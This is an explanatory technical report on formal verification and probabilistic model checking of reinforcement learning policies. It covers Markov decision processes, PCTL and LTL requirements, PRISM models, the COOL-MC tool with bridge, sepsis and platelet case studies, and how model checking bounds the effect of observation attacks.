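# Formal verification and model checking of reinforcement learning policies, and the targeted attacks they reveal

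## What a trained policy is and what it means to verify it

Formal verification of a reinforcement learning policy means using proof or exact computation, and not only trial runs, to determine how a learned decision rule behaves in a given model of its surroundings. The rule might turn an aircraft away from oncoming traffic, choose treatments for a patient or decide which bridges to repair this year. It is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to predict its behaviour by inspecting them, and it can score well on average but still fail in rare situations. The verification methods come partly from model checking, which computer scientists developed to find design errors in hardware and software, and partly from the analysis of neural networks as mathematical functions. A calculation that gives the probability of a failure can also be used to find small disturbances that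 cause it, so verification and attack share many of the same methods.

### Reinforcement learning and the Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action from an observation, to make the total reward as large as possible. The trained policy is the rule that remains when training ends. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a small Pacman game as its example. The agent observes where the player, a ghost and some food are, and moves up, down, left or right or carries straight on. It earns 100 points for collecting the food and loses one point otherwise. The safety requirement is to avoid the ghost, but no term in the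 reward refers to the ghost. An agent may learn to avoid it anyway if meeting it gets in the way of the food, but training doesn't guarantee this.

Reasoning about a policy requires a description of the world it acts in, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function Tr, where Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the modeller must include any relevant history in the state.

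A state is a list of numbers, called features. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models the upkeep of three bridges with seven features: the condition of each bridge from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), the money left, the year within a four-year budget cycle, the year within a twenty-year plan, and a technical flag for the start. Each year the agent chooses to do nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge. This gives 64 combinations, and a full budget covers 63 of them.

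A deterministic policy always picks the same action for the same observation. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and samples an action accordingly. Either kind is memoryless if it uses only the current observation, and the constructions below assume memoryless policies.

### Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain

An MDP by itself has no single probability of failure, because it doesn't specify which action to take in each state. A deterministic policy π fixes those actions, so the probability of moving from s to s′ is Tr(s, π(O(s)), s′), where O(s) is what the policy observes in state s. With no actions left to choose, these probabilities define the induced Markov chain.

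For a stochastic policy the chain needs one more step, a weighted sum over the actions:

Tr(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a four-state example. In state A, the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads from A to B with probability 0.2, and "down" never leads there, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

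The induced chain is often much smaller than the MDP because the policy never reaches many of the states. This reduction matters because the number of states in an MDP grows as the product of the sizes of all features, a problem called state explosion. The bridge MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, while the chain that Gross built to compute the failure probability has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Storm, a probabilistic model checker (a program that computes such probabilities from a model without sampling), used this chain to compute a probability of 0.0355 that some bridge fails within the twenty years. Such a computed probability is called a property value. The best possible policy in the same MDP achieves 0, and an average reward would not have shown this gap. Gross constructed many of the transition probabilities artificially, so 0.0355 is not an estimate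 for real bridges.

The O in the formula stands for what the policy observes, which in this model is normally the true state. In one experiment, Gross altered the observed year so that it always fell in the last budget cycle of the plan, but left the true calendar and the bridges' dynamics unchanged. The probability of failure roughly doubled, to 0.0754.

Anyone judging a verification result should also check that the chain was built from the policy that will run. Developers sometimes train a stochastic policy and then analyse it as if it always took its most probable action. Gross and Spieker computed both versions for Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of ever colliding was 0.0 when the policy always took its most probable action and 1.0 when the analysis included every action it might draw. The gap is probably this large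 because the requirement set no time limit, so even a rarely chosen bad action is eventually taken. The two versions agreed in two other games, but one can't know whether they will agree without doing the fuller computation.

### Permissive policies: a highest and a lowest value

Sometimes we don't know which action a policy will take, or with what probability. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the tool later used on the bridges, gives the example of a taxi whose fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. The taxi might take any action that its policy would choose at one of those levels. The paper describes this with a permissive policy, which assigns each state a set of actions instead of one.

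A permissive policy can allow two or more actions in a state without assigning them probabilities, so it does not reduce the MDP to a Markov chain. Because the model checker cannot average over these choices, it computes the extremes. Pmax is the highest probability of the described behaviour under any way of choosing among the allowed actions, and Pmin is the lowest.

Suppose a state permits two actions, one of which leads to failure with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.4. A stochastic policy that picks each half the time fails with probability 0.25. A permissive policy that allows both has a minimum failure probability of Pmin = 0.1 and a maximum of Pmax = 0.4. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.5, the policy meets it whichever action is chosen, and if the limit is 0.05, the policy always violates it. If the limit is 0.2, the result depends on how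 the action is chosen, so the analysis can't determine it without that information.

Permitting every action in every state gives back the original MDP. Its highest and lowest values describe the environment, not the trained policy, so reporting only those values does not verify the policy. In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, Gross and Spieker found that some way of playing reaches the other side with probability 1.0, but their trained policy does so with probability 0.7.

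### Testing, falsification and verification

Testing means sampling runs and counting failures. Falsification deliberately searches for one bad run. Verification aims to establish a statement about all the runs of a model.

ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid an intruder, shows how far apart these can be. Its designers computed a huge table of advisories from an MDP, then proposed compressing it by a factor of 1000 into a set of neural networks. These networks were not trained by reinforcement learning, but like a policy that was, they repeatedly choose actions while the environment responds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained on average 17.07 near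 mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. When the altitude difference shrank during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or seven in 150 million encounters. At least 93 of those hundred batches therefore contained no failures, so a tester who ran only one would most likely have found none.

Bak and Tran's method works backwards from the collision states. It computes which states could have come one second earlier and repeats this until it runs out of predecessors or reaches a legitimate starting position. To keep the computation finite, it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks run. Bak and Tran then replayed the bad runs on the original networks without the rounding, and the collisions still occurred. Finding a collision usually took less than a minute. When the altitude difference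 was shrinking, the search found a collision with the own aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, while the fastest in any collision found by random simulation was 343.

One failing run refutes a claim of safety. A search that finds none supports the claim only if it has covered every possible run, and this full coverage distinguishes verification from falsification. For a Markov chain, verification also accounts for the probability of each run. The 0.0355 for the bridges is the total probability of all failing runs in the model, so it has no sampling error. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) also moves from an aggregate score to a model of every treatment course a policy can produce.

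### What "sound" and "complete" promise

The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a verification method as sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds", so a sound method never declares an unsafe policy safe. It defines a method as complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real.

Many methods give up completeness for speed. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains everything that can happen and perhaps more. If the whole set is safe, so is the policy. If part of it is unsafe, the alarm may be false, because that part may contain only outcomes that can't happen. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a method sound only if its counterexamples are genuine as well as its proofs, and complete if it always produces a proof or a counterexample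 in finite time. A solver that sometimes raises false alarms can therefore be unsound by this definition but sound by the older one, which only requires that its proofs be correct. The rest of this report uses the older definition because it rules out the dangerous error of declaring an unsafe policy safe.

A verifier that is sound in theory can also be unsound in its implementation. Bak and Tran note that some network verifiers lose soundness through floating-point rounding error. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that exact methods rely on sophisticated solvers whose heuristics may also break soundness.

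Even a correct proof holds only for the model and property it was given. Bak and Tran proved safety when they restricted the controlled aircraft to between 1000 and 1200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The proof covers the system with rounding, and they warn that it doesn't carry over to the original networks. It also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and it checks for collisions only once a second. The choice of property matters too. Under the bridge policy, a bridge fails with probability 0.0355, falls into critical condition with probability 0.1191, and falls into poor condition with probability 0.3616. Whether the policy counts as safe depends on which of these outcomes the property covers. Such properties are usually written in PCTL, a formal language for requirements about probabilities.

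### Why safe decisions do not make a safe run

Much of the work on verifying neural networks checks one decision at a time. Such a check proves something about the network's output for every input in a set, without modeling the environment. For example, a well-known property of ACAS Xu is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A turn does not always prevent a collision. In one of the collisions Bak and Tran found, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is too slow for the turn to carry it clear. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back in.

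Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the general reason, which is that a policy, unlike an image classifier, helps to produce its own inputs, since each action shapes the next state. A car that drifts two centimetres to the left at each step makes no single serious error, but after fifty steps it is a metre off course, perhaps in a position that training hardly covered. Small risks also accumulate. If each step carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal error, the risk over a thousand steps is about 63%. Conversely, a bad decision does no harm if the policy never reaches the state in which it would make it. A closed-loop check, which analyses the policy and environment together over many steps, can tell these cases apart, but it takes much more computation.

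The analysis so far assumes that the policy's observations are accurate. An observation attack changes what the policy observes but not the true state. It can change each feature by at most ε, the attack bound. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the state is a number from 0 to 4, ε is 1, and the policy never reaches state 2. If an attack makes the policy observe 2 when the true state is 1, the policy chooses a different action and is certain to reach state 2. To cover every attack within the bound, the paper collects the actions that the policy would choose under each allowed false observation. These actions form a permissive policy, so Pmax and Pmin apply again, and their distance from the unattacked value gives the largest property impact an attack can have.

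| Question | What the check examines | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| One decision: can any input in this set lead to an unsafe action? | The network alone | A proof that none can, an input that does, or "unknown" |
| Many steps: how probable is a failure? | The induced Markov chain | One probability, exact for the model |
| Many steps: can any run reach an unsafe state? | Policy and environment together, often over-approximated | A proof that none can, a bad run, or "unknown" |
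| Under attack: how far can changes of at most ε shift the probability? | The MDP left by a permissive policy | Pmin and Pmax, to compare with the unattacked value |

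## How to model the environment and write down the safety requirement

Most of the checks in the table above need a model of the environment, and all of them need a precise requirement. Someone has to write both by hand, and a model checker cannot check whether either one matches reality.

### An MDP in a few lines of PRISM

PRISM is a probabilistic model checker. Its input language is also called PRISM, and Storm reads it too. The following complete model describes a robot that has to drive three cells down a corridor.

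```
mdp
const double c = 0.02;     // risk of collision in one fast move

module robot
  x   : [0..3] init 0;     // position; 3 is the goal
  hit : bool init false;   // has the robot collided?

  [slow] x<3 & !hit -> 0.5:(x'=x+1) + 0.5:(x'=x);
  [fast] x<3 & !hit -> 1-c:(x'=x+1) + c:(hit'=true);
  [stop] x=3 | hit  -> true;
endmodule

label "goal"      = x=3;
label "collision" = hit;
```

The state consists of two variables, each with a finite range. The three lines that start with square brackets are guarded commands. Each has an action name, a guard (the condition under which the action is available) and, after the arrow, the possible updates with their probabilities. A primed variable is the variable's value in the next state. A slow move succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, while a fast move succeeds with probability 0.98 and otherwise ends in a collision.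 The "stop" command keeps the robot in place once it has arrived or collided. The labels at the end name sets of states so that a requirement can refer to them.

The commands "slow" and "fast" have the same guard, so a policy has to choose between them. If the first line were "dtmc" (discrete-time Markov chain) by mistake, PRISM would pick each command with equal probability and display a warning. An analyst who overlooked the warning would verify a robot that chooses at random. PRISM also reports when the probabilities in a command don't sum to one, but it can't detect that 0.98 should have been 0.89. Expressions in an update refer to the state before the step, so (x1'=2)&(x2'=x1) gives x2 the old value of x1, not 2. PRISM displays no message if the analyst intended 2.

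The two variables allow eight combinations, but the model has only seven reachable states, because the robot can't collide after it has arrived. Counting the reachable states by hand for a small version of a model, and comparing the result with the tool's count, is an easy way to find a wrong guard.

### Requirements in PCTL

A PCTL requirement consists of the letter P, a bound on a probability, and a description of the runs that count toward that probability. The grammar in *Probabilistic Computation-Tree Logic (PCTL)* (Kfoury, 2018) has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a single state, for example "collision" or x<3. A path formula is true or false of a whole run and applies one temporal operator to state formulas. Putting P and a bound in front of a path formula makes a state formula.

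The table gives one safety requirement for each operator, using the definitions in PRISM's *The P operator*. The last two columns show the actual probabilities for two policies in the corridor model.

| Requirement | Runs that count | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| P<=0.01 [ X "collision" ] | Next: the robot collides in the very next step | 0.02 | 0 |
| P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ] | Eventually: it collides at some point | 0.059 | 0 |
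| P>=0.99 [ G !"collision" ] | Always: it never collides | 0.941 | 1 |
| P>=0.99 [ !"collision" U "goal" ] | Until: it reaches the goal and has not collided before | 0.941 | 1 |
| P<=0.01 [ F<=2 "collision" ] | Eventually, within two steps | 0.040 | 0 |
| P>=0.99 [ G<=2 !"collision" ] | Always, for two steps | 0.960 | 1 |
| P>=0.99 [ !"collision" U<=6 "goal" ] | Until, with arrival within six steps | 0.941 | 0.656 |

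"Always" and "until" have the same values in the unbounded rows only because this robot can't stand still forever. If it could, staying in its cell would satisfy the "always" requirement with probability 1 and the "until" requirement with probability 0. "Until" also places no condition on what happens after the robot reaches the goal. A weaker form, written W, forbids collisions before the robot reaches the goal but doesn't require it to get there.

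Step bounds count transitions, not hours or days. In the platelet model described below, each day takes two transitions, one for the order and one for the demand, so a bound of 200 steps covers 100 days.

Writing P=? instead of a bound returns the probability. On an MDP, a bound applies to every policy, and Pmin=? and Pmax=? return the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies. The "until" requirement is therefore false for the corridor MDP, since the robot could always drive fast, but true for the policy that always drives slowly. Pmax is worth computing before training because it shows whether a requirement is achievable. For the six-step version in the last row, Pmax is 0.981, even if the robot keeps track of the time and speeds up when it is running late. No policy can reach 0.99, so either the time limit or the threshold has to change.

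### Why a penalty for collisions does not enforce the bound

Penalizing collisions in the reward may not be enough to make the robot satisfy the "until" requirement. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step and C points for a collision. Driving slowly takes six steps on average, for an expected total of 4. Driving fast all the way has an expected total of about 6.47 − 0.059 × C. Even with C = 20, twice the reward for reaching the goal, driving fast has the higher expected total, about 5.3, so the best policy under this reward reaches the goal without a collision only 94.1% of the time.

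A larger penalty helps. As C rises from 40 to 44, the best policy slows down in one cell after another, and above 44 it drives slowly everywhere and meets the requirement. But the requirement's 0.99 doesn't appear in the reward, and finding the value 44 took the same kind of calculation on the model that verification performs. The value also changes with the risk per move and the reward for arriving. At C = 40, two policies with collision probabilities of 5.9% and 4.0% have the same expected total, so the total can't be converted back into a probability. If every way of moving carried some risk and the robot could stand still, the best policy under a very large penalty would be to never set out.

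Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress, and that some requirements have no equivalent scalar reward. A penalty can still be a sensible way to train a policy, but it can't replace verification.

### Requirements that need linear temporal logic

PCTL allows nesting as long as a P comes before every temporal operator. The "next" requirement in the table covers only the robot's first move, but P>=1 [ G P<=0.01 [ X "collision" ] ] extends it to every state the robot can reach.

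Strict PCTL does not allow one temporal operator directly inside another. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs, lets temporal operators combine freely. For example, the requirement that a robot stays supervised until it is safe for good can be written in LTL as "supervised" U (G "safe"). Inserting a P to make this legal PCTL, as in "supervised" U P>=1 [ G "safe" ], can change the meaning. Suppose a robot starts out safe but unsupervised, and then either stays safe forever or fails at the next step, with equal probability. The LTL formula holds for half the runs. The PCTL version has probability 0, because it requires supervision until the robot reaches a state from which permanent safety is certain, and the robot starts unsupervised in a state where it is not.

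To compute the probability that a run satisfies an LTL formula, a model checker first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels of each state in turn and tracks how much of the requirement the run has met. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again. The automaton for this requirement has three states and accepts a run if it returns to the first state infinitely often. The model checker then builds the product, in which each state pairs a state of the environment with a state of the automaton, and computes the probability that a run of the product is accepted. For this formula, the product has up to three times as many states as the original chain.

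The automaton also acts as memory, which matters when comparing a policy with the best possible one. If a single corridor connects the two offices, a memoryless deterministic robot turns the same way every time it reaches the middle, so it can't keep visiting both. Pmax for the same formula may still be 1, because the maximum is taken over policies that can remember where they have just been. Memory makes no such difference for plain "eventually" and "until" without step bounds, since some memoryless policy achieves the maximum probability and some memoryless policy achieves the minimum.

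PRISM's property language, described in *Syntax And Semantics*, includes both PCTL and LTL, so the tool may accept a formula that isn't PCTL. It also doesn't support every combination of operators. In the forum thread *Question about time-bounded operators*, a user reports that PRISM rejected a conjunction of two step-bounded operators under a single P. The user avoided the error by writing out the bound as a chain of "next" operators.

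### Where the probabilities come from in three studies

The corridor's probabilities are invented. Three 2026 studies by Gross, all using the tool COOL-MC, show where the numbers in larger models come from.

| Model | Origin of the probabilities | States | Transitions | Properties checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | Estimated from about 17,000 patient records | 717 | 112,821 | Survival; survival or death without severe organ failure; low blood pressure; use of particular doses |
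| Platelet inventory | Formula for random demand, with rates from a Dutch blood bank | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | Empty or full stock within 200 steps; empty stock with no low-stock warning |
| Three bridges | Partly from an earlier bridge model, mostly constructed | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | Any bridge failed, critical or poor; budget exhausted |

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* uses an existing benchmark model built from a database of intensive-care stays. The model groups patients' conditions into roughly 700 clusters, each described by its average values for 47 measurements. Its 25 actions combine five doses of intravenous fluid with five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. An artificial first state leads to each cluster in proportion to how often patients arrived in that condition, so the computed probabilities are averages over all arriving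 patients.

Writing all 47 measurements as PRISM variables produced files of several gigabytes and exhausted the memory. The model therefore stores only a number for each cluster, and COOL-MC looks up the measurements when the policy or a label needs them. The label for severe organ failure, "high_sofa", marks states in the top quarter of a standard organ-failure score. This threshold is relative and applies to a cluster's average, so an individual patient can be above it in a state without the label. The property !"high_sofa" U "survived" therefore only approximates "survives without severe organ failure".

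Gross did not need to estimate each transition in the platelet model separately, because demand follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts. Average demand varies by day of the week, from 8 units on Wednesdays to 1.75 on Saturdays, where one unit represents four platelet pools. The state records the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages, the pending order and the phase of the day. These variables have about 12.4 billion possible combinations, but fewer than 1.7 million can occur because total stock is limited to 30 units.

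The bridge model is the least grounded in data. Gross took the yearly deterioration probabilities for conditions 4 to 7 from an earlier model of a single bridge, where they described stay cables, and constructed the rest. The three bridges deteriorate independently, and only the budget connects them. Gross wrote the budget as a guard that makes a joint action available only if its cost is at most the money left. If the neural network chooses an action that the budget doesn't cover, the simulator substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, which here means doing nothing on all three bridges. Any property value for this model therefore describes the network together with that substitution rule, and a real deployment would need the same rule.

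### Errors in the model and the requirement

A property can hold simply because the model contains no way to violate it. In the bridge model, every bridge starts at condition 7 or better and loses at most one level per year, even without maintenance. The probability of a failure within the first six steps is therefore 0 for every policy, including one that never repairs anything. This problem can be detected by computing Pmax for the bad event on the full MDP. If Pmax is 0, the fact that the property holds is no evidence about the policy. When the full MDP is too large, one can instead check whether a deliberately bad policy violates the property, as it should.

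The same rule of one level per year prevents the model from representing a sudden collapse, even though Gross introduces the study with real collapses, including the Carola Bridge in Dresden in 2024, as reminders that failure can come without warning. The model also can't represent a flood that damages all three bridges at once. A practical way to find such gaps is to take a list of known incidents and try to write each one as a sequence of states in the model. If an incident can't be written this way, the model is missing a failure mode, and checking properties won't reveal that failure.

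Labels can miss failures that occur in the model. In the platelet model, "empty" means that total stock is zero. Under Gross's update rules, the pending order arrives in the same step in which the day's demand uses up the old stock. If patients need 12 units and the bank has 8, with another 6 on order, 4 units of demand go unmet, but the next state contains 6 units and does not count as empty. The probability of an empty stock is therefore not the probability of a shortage. A variable that records unmet demand would fix this. "Full" is also only a rough proxy for waste, since old units can expire on a half-empty shelf.

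Some requirements cover too short a period. The bridge model ends after twenty years, so "eventually failed" means "failed within the plan", and a policy is not penalized for leaving three bridges about to collapse. An additional property on the bridges' condition in year 20 would reveal this. In Gross's weight-space study, language models wrote the weights of six small networks for a taxi that had to complete two jobs, and all six completed both with probability 1. When Gross extended the task to three jobs, two of the six completed it with probability 0, because they failed in states beyond those the original property covered.

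Probabilities estimated from patient records can also be wrong. The sepsis model has 717 × 25, or nearly 18,000, combinations of state and treatment, slightly more than the number of patients in its data. Each patient contributes several steps, but doctors choose some treatments more often than others, so some combinations may rest on very few cases. If 20 recorded cases include no deaths, the estimated risk is 0, but even with a true risk of 14%, there is about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no deaths. The records also reflect treatment between 2001 and 2012, and the benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice.

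A formula avoids the shortage of data but can be wrong about rare events. Gross cut off platelet demand at 20 units per day, which excludes the demand expected on roughly one Wednesday in 10,000. This hardly matters when the probability being estimated is a few percent. But the study also reports that the best possible policy runs out of platelets with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, which can't be taken literally because the cut-off excluded far more likely events.

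Finally, the policy may have been trained in a simulator that differs from the formal model. This wasn't a problem in the three studies, because the agent trained on the same MDP that Gross then verified. For a policy from a large or continuous simulator, Gross suggests using a small PRISM model as a debugging aid. Faults found in that model may also appear in the simulator, but the guarantees don't carry over. Running the policy in the simulator allows a direct comparison with the formal model. If the model checker computes a failure probability of 0.0355, then 10,000 simulated runs should fail between about 320 and 390 times. A count well outside that range means that the two environments differ in a way that affects this property. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both environments may contain the same mistake.

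### Probabilities known only within a range

All three studies use a single number for each transition probability. An interval MDP replaces it with a lower and an upper limit, and PRISM supports such models. A robust MDP is more general because its set of possible transition functions need not consist of separate intervals. In both cases, the analysis computes the worst outcome over the allowed set, and a second computation can find the best.

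Suppose the risk of a collision on a fast move in the corridor is between 0.01 and 0.03. The policy that always drives fast then reaches the goal without a collision with a probability between 0.913 and 0.970. Whatever the true risk is within that range, the policy meets a requirement of 0.90 and fails one of 0.99. Whether it meets a requirement of 0.95 depends on the true risk, so the analyst needs better data to decide.

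Intervals estimated from data are also uncertain. If each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, several thousand of the sepsis model's 112,821 intervals can be expected to miss it. A guarantee for the whole model needs much wider intervals, and because the analysis assumes every error goes in the worst direction at once, the resulting bound can be too pessimistic to be useful. Intervals also don't restore anything the modeller left out, such as a transition from good condition to sudden collapse, because they apply only to transitions already in the model.

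## How to compute the probability that a policy fails

To compute a trained policy's property value, COOL-MC builds the induced Markov chain by querying the policy state by state. It then passes the chain to Storm, which solves a system of equations for the probability.

### Building only what the policy can reach

Construction begins at the initial state. COOL-MC feeds the observation of that state to the network, reads off the action and adds only the states to which this action can lead. It repeats this for every new state until no more appear. In pseudocode:

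```
build(MDP, policy, property):
    chain   = empty
    waiting = [initial state]
    while waiting is not empty:
        s = take a state out of waiting
        if s is already in chain: continue
        add s and its labels to chain
        if s already settles the property:
            add a loop from s to s with probability 1
            continue
        a = policy(observation of s)
        for each s' with Tr(s, a, s') > 0:
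            add the transition s -> s' with probability Tr(s, a, s')
            put s' in waiting
    return chain

answer = solve(build(MDP, policy, property), property)
```

The algorithm in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* is recursive and follows each branch to its end before starting the next, but this order does not affect the finished chain.

Construction can stop at any state where the property is already settled, which keeps the chain smaller. If the property is whether any bridge fails, for example, the construction needn't continue past the first failure. In Gross's bridge study, the chain for that property has 27,856 states, while the chain for whether any bridge falls into poor condition has only 5,174, because that question is settled earlier in a run.

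This procedure works with any network architecture because it uses only the network's outputs. COOL-MC gets one output for each reachable state by running the network as it would run in use. The bridge policy has four hidden layers of 512 neurons each. Doubling the number of layers would make each query slower but would not complicate the proof. Methods that analyze whole ranges of inputs at once have to translate the layers into mathematical constraints, which restricts the networks they can handle.

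The method needs finite sets of reachable states and actions, and a memoryless policy. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so it can give different outputs for the same state unless the state includes the relevant history. Adding that history makes the model larger.

### A worked example: the robot and the pit

Suppose a robot moves along a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. It starts in cell 2, and a run ends when it reaches the pit in cell 0 or its dock in cell 3. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot one cell in the opposite direction. The policy chooses right when the robot observes a cell below 3 and left otherwise. It never chooses left during a run while the robot observes its true position, but it can under attack.

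The construction takes four steps:

| State taken from the list | Action | Transitions added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | to 3 with probability 0.9, to 1 with probability 0.1 |
| 3 (dock) | none, the run is over | to itself |
| 1 | right | to 2 with probability 0.9, to 0 with probability 0.1 |
| 0 (pit) | none, the run is over | to itself |

Let h₁ and h₂ be the probabilities of ever reaching the pit from cells 1 and 2. From cell 1, the robot falls into the pit with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to cell 2. From cell 2, it docks with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to cell 1. Hence:

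h₁ = 0.1 + 0.9 · h₂

h₂ = 0.1 · h₁

Substituting the first equation into the second gives h₂ = 0.01 + 0.09 · h₂, so 0.91 · h₂ = 0.01 and h₂ = 1/91, or about 0.011.

Adding up the probabilities of the runs that reach the pit gives the same number. The robot reaches the pit if two moves in a row go wrong, which has probability 0.01. Before that, it may go from cell 2 to cell 1 and back any number of times, each time with probability 0.09. The total is 0.01 × (1 + 0.09 + 0.09² + …) = 0.01 / 0.91 = 1/91.

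The policy therefore meets the requirement P<=0.02 [ F "pit" ] and narrowly misses P<=0.01 [ F "pit" ]. More training can't lower the probability of reaching the pit, because going right is the best action in both cells and 1/91 is therefore also Pmin for the full MDP. A designer who needs 0.01 has to make the robot's moves more reliable. A robot that always goes left reaches the pit with probability 81/91, about 0.89, which is Pmax.

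### Solving large systems, and the error that remains

Elimination by hand works for two unknowns, but the work grows with the cube of the number of states. Standard elimination could take about 20 trillion operations for a chain as large as the bridge example, so model checkers usually solve large systems iteratively.

Model checkers first examine which states can reach which others. A state that can't reach the failure gets the value 0, and a state that is certain to reach it gets 1. This step involves no rounding, so these 0s and 1s are exact. The step is also necessary because every number satisfies the dock's equation, h₃ = h₃, so the equation can't determine h₃.

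The solver then gives all other states a starting value of 0 and applies the equations again and again, using the values from the previous round on the right-hand side. After k rounds, the value of a state is the probability of reaching the failure within k steps. It rises toward the true answer from below. A second calculation that starts from 1 falls toward the same answer from above. For h₂, the two calculations give:

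| Rounds | From below | From above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0109 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.010981 | 0.01171 |
| 8 | 0.010988 | 0.01105 |

Many solvers run only the calculation from below and stop once a round changes the values by less than some threshold, commonly one millionth. But a small change doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose that at each step a machine fails with probability one in ten million, finishes its work with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Since failing and finishing are equally likely, it fails before finishing with probability 0.5. The first round raises the value from 0 to 0.0000001, which is less than the threshold, so the solver stops and reports 0.0000001. If the solver instead measures the change relative to the current value, it runs for about 900,000 rounds and stops at 0.083, which is closer but still well below 0.5.

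Running both calculations and stopping when their results are close removes this danger, because the true value lies between them. For the slow machine, this takes about 70 million rounds. PRISM and Storm both offer such two-sided methods. Both can also calculate with exact fractions, which would return exactly 1/91 but takes more time and memory.

Rounding adds a much smaller error, which matters mainly when a probability equals the limit. The robot reaches the pit within two steps with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 0.010000000000000002, so a model checker could wrongly report a violation.

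The stopping problem affects only some results. A property with a bound of 200 steps needs exactly 200 rounds. The bridge chain can't return to an earlier year, so its values stop changing after about twenty rounds. For a chain with long loops, a very small probability is hard to judge without knowing which solver produced it and with what threshold. In this field, an "exact" value usually means one without sampling error.

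### Frozen lake and taxi

Gross and three co-authors tested the tool in 2022 on several standard environments. In frozen lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a frisbee and must avoid four holes. It moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The trained policy falls into a hole with probability 0.18.

This policy is the best possible one for reaching the frisbee, even though it sounds poor. On this map, solving the equations for the optimal policy gives a success probability of 14/17, or 0.82. The trained policy takes a risk in only one cell, which is between two holes. A policy that always pushed against the upper edge would never fall in the water, because it would only slide along the top row, but it would never reach the frisbee either.

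The taxi has to take passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. Its MDP has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, but the Markov chain induced by the trained policy has only 252 states and 507 transitions, and took under five seconds to build. Storm computed that this policy runs out of fuel with probability 0 and completes two jobs with probability 1.

Some policies reduce the model less. In an abstraction of the Atari game James Bond, the policy reached 159,744 of 172,032 states. Building that chain took 1,997 seconds and solving it took 0.28 seconds, so nearly all the time was spent querying the network and expanding states. Memory can also run out, as it did for a larger collision-avoidance grid.

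### Policies that choose at random

The 2022 version of COOL-MC treated a stochastic policy as if it always took its most probable action. Gross and Spieker removed this restriction in 2024 with a small change to the construction. At each state, their program adds the successors of every action the policy takes with probability above zero. This produces an MDP, because a state can still have several actions. The weighted sum over actions given earlier then turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

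They compared the result with two baselines. One follows only the most probable action, and the other checks the full MDP without any policy, which here gives the highest probability that any policy could achieve. Each cell below gives the probability, the number of states and the total time.

| Game and event | Most probable action only | All actions, weighted | Full MDP, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|
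| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

The weighted chain has as many states as the full MDP in all three games, probably because a network of this kind ends in a function that gives every action a nonzero probability, so the policy can reach every state the environment allows. The incremental construction therefore loses its main advantage. The chain still has fewer transitions than the MDP, because several actions often lead to the same next state. In Avoidance, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles, the number of transitions falls from about 1.5 million to 892,000.

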